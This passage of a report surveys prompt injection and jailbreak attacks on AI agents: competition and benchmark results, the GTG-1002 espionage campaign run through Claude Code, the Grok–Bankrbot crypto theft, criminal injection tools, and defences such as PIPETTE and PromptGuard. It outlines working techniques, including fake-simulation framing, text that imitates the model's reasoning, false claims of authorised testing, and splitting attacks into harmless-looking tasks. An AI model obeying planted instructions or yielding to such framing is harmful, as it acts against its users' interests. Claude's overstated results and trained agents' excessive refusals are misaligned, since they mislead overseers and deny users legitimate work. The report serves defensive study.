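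Anthropic proposed the competition and helped design it, and its models did best. Participants couldn't see the names of the models they attacked, so they can't have deliberately gone easier on Claude. The models with higher attack success rates also didn't have more participants attacking them. The choice of scenarios could still have suited some models better than others.

### From robust models to weaker ones

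After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 had originally worked on Opus 4.5, but those succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a model anyone can download, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1 per cent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The organisers' explanation is that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions, and other models share that weakness. Simpler tricks work on weak models, but robust models have learned to resist them.

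An attacker who practises in private on a free model will probably not find an attack that works on the most robust commercial models. They have to practise on the commercial model itself, where the company may notice. But an attack that works on one of these models is likely to work on many other products, so one discovery can endanger users of agents that the attacker has never tried.

One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake set of controls, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful general strategy was to plant text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3 per cent of attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. Emotional appeals worked in only 1.6 per cent of attempts.

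Many successful attacks failed when they were run again on the same model, even for the Claude and GPT models, where the repeat rate was comparatively high. Since the competition tested each attack only once, some of the 8,648 successes were partly luck, and some attacks that counted as failures would have worked on another try.

More capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack. The organisers compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. This suggests that more capable models are somewhat safer, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2.

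The link between capability and security looked stronger among models from the same company. Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, 1.0 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Haiku 4.5, in order of decreasing capability. The repeated attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added afterwards, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their general capability, and a buyer can't infer an agent's security from its scores on other tests.

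### An earlier competition and a smaller one

Gray Swan had held a larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. In 44 scenarios, they tried to make agents break their operators' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, more than 60,000 of which succeeded.

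The 2025 participants could attack in two ways. They could type to the agent as its user, or they could plant instructions in data that it would read. Planted instructions worked far better:

| Type of violation | Attacker is the user | Attacker plants text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
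| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

This is probably because developers had spent years training models to refuse harmful requests from users, and much less time training them to refuse harmful requests inside a log file or a web page. But participants chose how to attack, and the mix of scenarios differed between the two methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of where the text came from.

The table gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent for both methods combined. But the competition recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4 per cent, and Gray Swan reports rates of 1.47 to 6.49 per cent for individual models. The table apparently averages over something other than single attempts. All these figures describe the same competition, but agents look almost four times as vulnerable at 12.7 per cent as at 3.4 per cent.

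Attempts succeeded at nearly the same rate in 2025 (3.4 per cent) and 2026 (3.2 per cent), but agents may still have improved, because the competitions used different rules and models. The 2026 competition allowed only planted text, which should raise the success rate because planted text had been the more effective method. It also rejected attacks that the agent revealed, which should lower the rate.

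The organisers of the 2025 competition then made a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks and ran it on 19 models. After one attack per scenario, the models had broken the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. After ten, most of them were close to 100 per cent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* shows that the attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. All the models are now old, but most of them gave way within ten attacks even in scenarios where the first had failed.

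Gray Swan intended to follow the 2026 competition with quarterly rounds. In a separate contest called Security Arena, held in March and April 2026, participants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 automated defenders, all running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also reports results for the organisers' own attacker and defender, which played 50 matches in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios, between 22 and 48 per cent in five, and less than 20 per cent in nine, including three where it never won.

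The model, the attacker and the defender were the same throughout, so differences between scenarios must account for nearly all of this spread. gpt-oss-20b would have looked extremely vulnerable if the organisers had kept only the seven scenarios that were easiest to attack, and fairly safe if they had kept only the nine hardest.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer that published detailed numbers. The model's card gives separate results by kind of agent, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were used.

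In a restricted coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a desktop, with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, attackers succeeded in three fewer with safeguards, which is weak evidence of how much safeguards help in general.

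The perfect coding score also warrants caution, because AI Now's altered library later worked against Claude Code with Opus 4.8, a newer model. Anthropic's test evidently didn't include that kind of attack.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model in the series, performed on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. A single attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts and in 63 per cent with 100. Rates for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 per cent.

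These results can be compared with what the formula for repeated attempts would predict if every case were equally easy:

| Test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 on a desktop, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The prediction for Opus 4.5 is close to the measured rate over ten attempts but far too high over 100, because every attack failed in about a third of the cases. As in CAISI's experiment, the average combines cases that are easy to attack with cases that are hard to attack. This is reassuring for users whose tasks are in the hard group, but the published averages don't show which tasks those are.

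Newer Claude models have much lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test as 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Attackers reached 33.6 per cent against Opus 4.5 with fewer attempts, but possibly on a different Gray Swan benchmark, so part of the fall could be due to a change of test. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 used a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, the name of the 2025 competition, while the chart for Opus 5 refers to a benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

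Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. In the tests of coding and computer-use agents, without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products, it also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested. So a model can get better at resisting prompt injection while becoming more willing to help malicious users.

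Comparable numbers for OpenAI and Google are scarcer. OpenAI's 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from different attacks from those used on Opus 5, so it doesn't show which model is safer. The Gemini results here come from Gray Swan's competition and benchmark, and cover models Google has since replaced.

### How a scoring error turned 1.2 per cent into 21.7

All of these rates depend on the test software counting correctly. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026), an independent researcher, found that one unnamed benchmark for indirect prompt injection often miscounted.

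The most misleading error was that the software recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, without checking what the agent did with it. For example, a user might ask an agent to check that every supplier on a list is in the company's database, and the list might contain a hidden instruction to look up the suppliers' bank details as well. Both tasks need a database query, so the software would record a successful attack even if the agent ignored the hidden instruction and did only what the user asked.

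Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs with the original rule and with a corrected one that also checked the content of each tool call. The original rule counted 56 runs as successes (21.7 per cent), but only three (1.2 per cent) were real successes by the corrected rule.

The benchmark also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Its software recognised only four descriptions of where to plant the attack text. In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios, the description was worded differently, so the software planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack. In those runs, the agent saw only whatever text was already in the shared test environment.

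On that benchmark, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B had a reported attack success rate of 62.8 per cent, but the rate was zero in Shaw's corrected version. The model opened the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks and finished the user's task in 72 per cent of them, but it never followed the attacker's instructions, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the zero.

Another model, Gemma 4 12B, had appeared unable to use tools because the benchmark asked it to open files that didn't exist. A third, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, couldn't produce valid tool calls and failed all ten trivial tasks. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable instead of giving it a low attack success rate, which would have made it look like one of the safest models.

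Shaw's audit doesn't show that published rates are generally too high, because it covered only one benchmark with five tools and used fixed attacks that were subtler than many real ones. Shaw warns that the zero rate for Llama doesn't mean the model is safe, since a blunter or adaptive attack might work. Errors can also hide successful attacks, as the judging model's mistakes probably did in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark for coding agents.

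Shaw could find the errors only by reading the benchmark's code and data, because the benchmark had saved percentages but not what the agents did. Shaw's replacement saves every tool call and does not start if the planted text has no valid location or the user's task is impossible. AgentDojo already avoids the worst of the scoring errors because it checks the accounts after each run, and a harmless query and a stolen record leave different traces there.

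### Eight rates for one model

Different tests have given Claude Opus 4.5 success rates from 0.5 to 83 per cent:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Attempts in the 2026 competition that succeeded and stayed concealed |
| 1.4% | Attacks that succeeded in Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards |
| 2.5% | Attacks from the 2026 competition that worked when repeated |
| 4.7% | Single strong attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark |
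| 33.6% | Cases on that benchmark broken within ten attempts |
| 35.1% | Scenarios in the 2026 competition that anyone broke |
| 63% | Cases on Gray Swan's benchmark broken within 100 attempts |
| 83% | Desktop attacks in RedTeamCUA, chosen because they had worked well on earlier agents |

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and 0.5 per cent of them succeeded. Those successes broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35.1 per cent. The second percentage is more useful to a company that wants to know whether its agent can be hijacked at all.

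Anthropic's browser figure is also a share of attacks, counting those that succeeded out of all those the agent encountered. Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. If the successes were spread evenly, a rate of 1.4 per cent would mean that at least one attack succeeded in about three-quarters of the environments. If they were concentrated in a few environments, there might have been none in the others. Two developers could therefore publish the same rate for agents that differ widely in the share of environments where any attack succeeded.

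The choice of attacks explains much of the remaining difference. Most of the repeated attacks behind the 2.5 per cent rate had originally worked on weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on robust ones. RedTeamCUA's choice of cases raised its rate. Safeguards also matter. Without them, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the same browser test was 8 per cent.

A small test can also produce a low rate by chance. When Shaw ran 43 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, one succeeded, a rate of 2.3 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.1 per cent. Even if none had succeeded, the true rate could have been as high as 8.2 per cent. Much larger tests are needed to tell two robust models apart, or to show that a defence has improved one of them.

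The fairest comparisons use the same attacks, scenarios and number of attempts for both models, as in the fall from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Even then, the newer model may have had an advantage, because Gray Swan gave each AI company the attacks that had worked on its models to help it make later models safer. Training on those attacks protects the company's users against them, but the company's next score on similar attacks will partly reflect that training. CAISI tested a model that had improved in much the same way, and needed new attacks to show how much of the old weakness remained.

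## Attacks by criminals and states

Tests measure how often attacks work when tried, but not how often criminals and governments try them. Some reports of real attacks show only an attempt, meaning that someone planted an instruction or sent a jailbreak. Others show success, meaning that the model did what the attacker wanted, or harm, meaning that a victim lost money, data or control of a system. Instructions hidden on a web page count as an attempt even if no agent reads them. Most public evidence of prompt injection outside the laboratory is of attempts, while the evidence of harm is stronger for jailbreaks.

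### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected intruders using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The group stole data, but Anthropic doesn't name the victims or estimate the damage.

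The operators built software that ran several copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. An operator entered a target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. The operator then reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one sequence Anthropic describes, which ran from the first scan to exploring the network from inside, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

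Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators had to jailbreak it. They claimed to work for security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password works on a server, which administrators often need to do. Claude did these tasks without seeing their wider purpose.

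The operators' claim that they were doing authorised testing was much like the false claims of human review that got past Anthropic's classifiers. In both cases, the model couldn't verify the claimed approval. Dividing the work into separate tasks made the operators' story more believable, because each task contained little that could contradict it.

The operators had to maintain their story through days of break-ins, whereas a false note of review has to fool a classifier for only one exchange. Their story eventually failed because the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. This supports UK AISI's advice to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, although detection came too late to prevent every intrusion. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It also improved its classifiers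 for cyberattacks.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Its shorter summary adds that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain in either document whether the percentage is a share of actions, hours or something else. In the two examples with working times, the operator's share of the time was between 1 and 14 per cent, which roughly fits the estimate. But Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that the group did by hand or with other models.

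Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, so its share of the useful work was probably smaller than its share of the activity.

Anthropic cites the speed of the requests as part of its evidence that Claude was working autonomously. Its summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was very large, but the corrected speed is still too fast for a person typing commands, so it still supports Anthropic's conclusion.

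The more serious objection is that outsiders can't check the account. The full report gives no network addresses or malware samples that would let other companies look for the same intruders, and no evidence for blaming China. Anthropic had good reasons not to name victims, and it shared information privately with authorities and industry partners. But readers have to trust a company that also used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, including its own model.

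Anthropic's next major report on misuse, in September 2026, drew the same criticism. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". According to WDBO, Anthropic's report includes samples of malicious code and prompts, which partly answers the complaint. The central claim about GTG-1002 also seems credible because it was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose safeguards had failed against real attackers.

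Before GTG-1002, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. According to CyberScoop, the September 2026 report covers a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure doesn't measure successful attacks, because one operation can use several accounts and Anthropic may ban an account before anyone uses it to do damage.

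### Instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion mostly static pages, including blogs and forums. The archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

Google first searched for phrases that commonly appear in prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, because researchers and teachers quote these phrases when writing about the subject. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. The method could miss instructions that didn't use familiar wording.

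Most of what Google found fell into six groups:

- Pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance from website owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context.
- Attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business.
- Attempts to keep agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading.
- Attempts to steal data.
- Attempts to delete the files on a user's computer.

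Google classed only the last two groups as malicious. It found a few attempts at data theft, which were less sophisticated than the other kinds. Most authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks. Google found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025, and considered the file-deletion attempts unlikely to work.

Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google treats the rise as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

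The security company Forcepoint published its own findings the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten injections on live web pages. One targeted agents that can spend their users' money and gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another asked AI systems to credit a consultant and recommend his services. Forcepoint considers the PayPal text ready to use in an attack because it is so specific. Neither the magazine nor Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that any agent paid.

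Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains and takes this as a sign of organised tools. But Help Net Security notes that neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### Text aimed at AI reviewers

Some attackers target the AI systems that companies use to detect fraud and malware. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported what it considered the first observed use of indirect prompt injection to evade AI review of advertisements. A scam page contained hidden text meant to persuade the reviewing system to approve it. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* adds that Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for building indirect prompt injections.

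UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, has used a similar method. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing text meant to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of its code. The prompt's reference to nuclear weapons suggests that the group wanted to trigger the model's safeguards and make it refuse to examine the file, whereas jailbreaks are meant to prevent refusals.

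These attacks succeed if the reviewing system gives the wrong verdict or none at all, so they don't need an agent that can send email or run commands. The attacker also knows that such a system will probably read the text, whereas someone who plants instructions on an obscure web page has to wait for a suitable agent to visit.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals are also selling tools that write injections. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, described advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint is the original source for the many news reports that followed.

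The email tool hides instructions by making the text the same colour as the background. One PDF that Proofpoint examined looked like a confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to email spreadsheets to the attacker. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would read the instruction where the seller had put it. Ordinary malware scanners did not flag the file because it contained no malware.

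The calendar tool puts instructions in a meeting's agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar before they accepted it, so an assistant summarising the calendar could read it without any action by the recipient. The text told the assistant to upload data and then delete the instructions. Zenity had used a calendar invitation against Comet a few months earlier, so the tool closely follows published research. The sellers were also planning to put instructions in online advertisements, which would let them reach agents on websites they don't control.

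These advertisements are evidence that criminals are preparing attacks, but they don't show that any have succeeded. Proofpoint suspects that criminals haven't switched to attacking agents on a large scale because deceiving people still works so well. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint hadn't established that criminals were widely using the techniques.

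The security company Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose by 67 per cent from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that talk of jailbreaking grew by about three-quarters over the same period. But skilled criminals are increasingly turning to models they can download and run on rented servers, and some remove the safety training themselves. Someone with such a model doesn't need a jailbreak, so jailbreaking could decline even as criminals use AI more.

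### Money taken from an agent's wallet

The clearest case of a prompt injection that cost someone money came in May 2026. It involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on instructions posted on X. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its agent, and Grok's account had one.

According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result as a reply that tagged Bankrbot. The reply contained an order to transfer money, which Bankrbot carried out as if the owner of Grok's wallet had given it. The attacker received about $200,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker had noticed beforehand that Grok's wallet held a membership token that gave it wider transfer rights.

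Grok couldn't move the money itself, but Bankrbot could, and it treated anything Grok published as an instruction from Grok, even when Grok was only translating a stranger's Morse code. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies for this reason. Bankr left this block out of the new version and restored it after the theft. A Bankr developer reported that 80 per cent of the money had been returned, which left a loss of about $40,000.

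A second theft from Bankr is harder to classify. On 19 May the company announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more and attributes the theft to another manipulation of Grok and Bankrbot. This explanation comes from Yu Xian, a founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist. But his post quotes a reply from Bankrbot's X account, so the explanation may have come from the trading agent.

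Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of a login to his Bankr account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys another way. Bankr also told users to check their devices for malware. The role of prompt injection is still unclear, although the harm is well established.

In November 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that attackers had used AI agents to break into financial companies and transfer crores of rupees (a crore is ten million). Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* describes attackers who used publicly available AI hacking tools and got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers. CERT-In reported further unauthorised payments on 20 November but gave no amount, according to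 Khaleej Times' *India cyber agency warns of unauthorised payment transactions* (2026). The attackers seem to have used their own agents instead of hijacking the victims', and these accounts do not show that they needed a jailbreak.

### Why the counts may be wrong

Several of the largest published figures measure something other than attacks. Flashpoint (2026), which sells threat intelligence, reported more than 22 million illicit discussions of AI. Many of these could be boasts, questions or advertisements. One seller in Bitsight's study claimed that an AI hacking tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

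The security company ESET examined 900,000 agent skills in the first half of 2026. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). Like Ox Security's figures, these counts measure what people could install. They don't show how many people installed the malicious skills or what those people lost.

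Security companies profit when customers are worried, and news coverage can exaggerate even a cautious study. AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers, who had found mostly pranks and crude experiments. Researchers' own tests can also be counted as attacks. One article called Tenet's false crash reports an active exploit campaign, and one of Google's examples of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment.

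Many real attacks probably go unnoticed. A hijacked agent uses the victim's account and permissions, so an email it sends to a thief looks like any other email from that user. To recognise the hijack, an investigator needs to know what the agent read just before it acted. Many ordinary logs record the action but not the text that caused it, and the attacker may have told the agent to delete that text. AI companies can look for misuse of their own models, but they can't monitor a downloaded model running on a criminal's server. Anthropic says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is.

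The best-documented injections left unusually public evidence. Anyone could read Grok's reply on X and follow the transfer on the blockchain. In the Cline compromise, Bargury could recover the suspicious issue title because a public archive had kept a copy. An attacker who hijacks an assistant through a private inbox leaves no such public record, and the victim may discover only that some files have leaked.

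## Defences and how they held up

A hijacked agent may leave little evidence, so victims can't rely on discovering an attack afterwards. Developers try to prevent hijacks by training models to rank instructions by source and by screening incoming text with detectors. Both make attacks harder, but persistent attackers have usually got past them. Developers can get stronger protection by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, or by restricting what the agent can do, but these measures make the agent less useful.

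### Training models to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking in which the developer's and user's instructions count for more than text the agent reads through its tools. To teach it, a developer can record what an agent does with a clean document, plant an instruction in that document, and train the model to behave as it did before. Alternatively, the developer can let the agent act on the altered document and reward good outcomes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write this reward as:

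*r* = *U* · (1 − *A*)

*U* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task, and each is otherwise 0. The agent earns the reward only if it does the user's task and not the attacker's. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that refuses whenever a document looks suspicious leaves the user's task unfinished.

Training a model to resist attacks adds little or nothing to the cost of running it, and works well against familiar attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to prefer the user's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks on the same model succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The paper compares this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed against new ones.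 The only training that gave real robustness in that field generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

Developers therefore need a supply of new attacks. OpenAI trained a model to produce attacks against Atlas, and He et al. tested whether finding more attacks leads to a safer agent.

### A larger collection and a weaker agent

He and colleagues ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice cases. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75 per cent of the cases and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each copy and recorded the worst result. They did the same with a second model and a second training method.

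| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 tasks | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recorded examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, recorded examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, but it produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. Only one of the differences is large, and on Llama PISmith collected only 7 per cent more attacks than RL-Hammer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but only weak evidence that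 it makes an agent worse.

The likely explanation is repetition. A program that earns rewards for successful attacks may find one trick that works and keep using it. Both programs also reward variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that it met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues built an attack program with an extra reward for new strategies:

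*r*(coverage) = *S* · (1 − *E*)

*S* is 1 if the attack succeeds, and *E*, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the strategies already found explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack scores close to zero. Agents trained on this program's attacks did best in all four setups, with one to eight of the 40 tasks hijacked. But its collections of attacks were also the largest, so greater variety may not be the only reason. A language model estimated *E*, and the researchers haven't checked its estimates against human judgement.

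Training can also make an agent so cautious that it finishes fewer ordinary tasks. After Llama was trained on recorded examples containing RL-Hammer's attacks, it finished 15.46 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21 per cent. The full method from He and colleagues, also called PIPETTE, avoids this loss. It trains the agent to check before each action whether the latest text contains an instruction and whether the planned step serves the user's request. During training, it also compares how likely each token would be if the model were told to ignore the planted text and if it were told to obey it. This comparison shows which parts of a response need correcting, whereas a single reward for the whole task doesn't. With the full method, Llama finished 41.24 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training.

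PIPETTE training also worked fairly well against adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task. The stronger of two such attacks hijacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 37 of the 40 tasks before the training and on four afterwards. OpenAI had already trained that model to follow an instruction hierarchy, but that wasn't enough by itself to prevent the hijackings.

A better-equipped attacker might still defeat PIPETTE. The attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters and no information about the defence. The same kind of search hijacked a Meta-SecAlign model on five of the 40 tasks (12.5 per cent), compared with the 96 per cent reported by Nasr and colleagues. Part of that gap must come from the weak Llama model in the PIPETTE test, because the search hijacked it on only seven tasks even without a defence. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget may succeed more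 often.

### Detectors and the data they discard

A detector is a separate model that checks emails, documents and other tool output for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Developers can add one without retraining the agent's main model. Constitutional Classifiers screen for jailbreaks in a similar way, but they can block a whole exchange with little loss because the user's request is itself harmful. Blocking everything loses more in a prompt injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the planted text often sits next to information the agent needs.

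For example, a user might ask an agent to pay an invoice after an attacker has added a harmful sentence to it. If the detector discards the invoice, the attack fails, but the agent no longer has the amount or the payee. Removing only the harmful sentence would be better, but the detector would have to locate it exactly.

He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with PromptGuard, a detector that discards everything in a tool output it flags. These are the results on Qwen3-4B for a fixed attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation:

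| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% |

PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but with it the agent finished only about half as many tasks as with no defence. PromptGuard's effectiveness also depended heavily on the style of attack. Another fixed attack succeeded 31.19 per cent of the time with PromptGuard and 41.90 per cent without it.

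PromptGuard reduced the number of tasks completed when documents contained planted text but not when they didn't, so a company that tests it only on ordinary work would miss the drop. The filter that protected Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the desktop had a similar drawback.

Rewriting a document instead of discarding it may keep more useful information. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested rewriting against planted instructions that blend in with a document's subject. Paraphrasing the text before the agent read it prevented more attacks than the detector Llama Guard 4 on three families of leading models, and it didn't cause extra refusals. But a defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku could be useless on Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the prompting-based defences eliminated the risk in financial documents. The study used only 90 cases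 per condition for its main defences and 45 for Llama Guard, and real business documents are longer and denser than its test documents.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Their results for some of the prompt injection defences were:

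| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect planted instructions | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects planted instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

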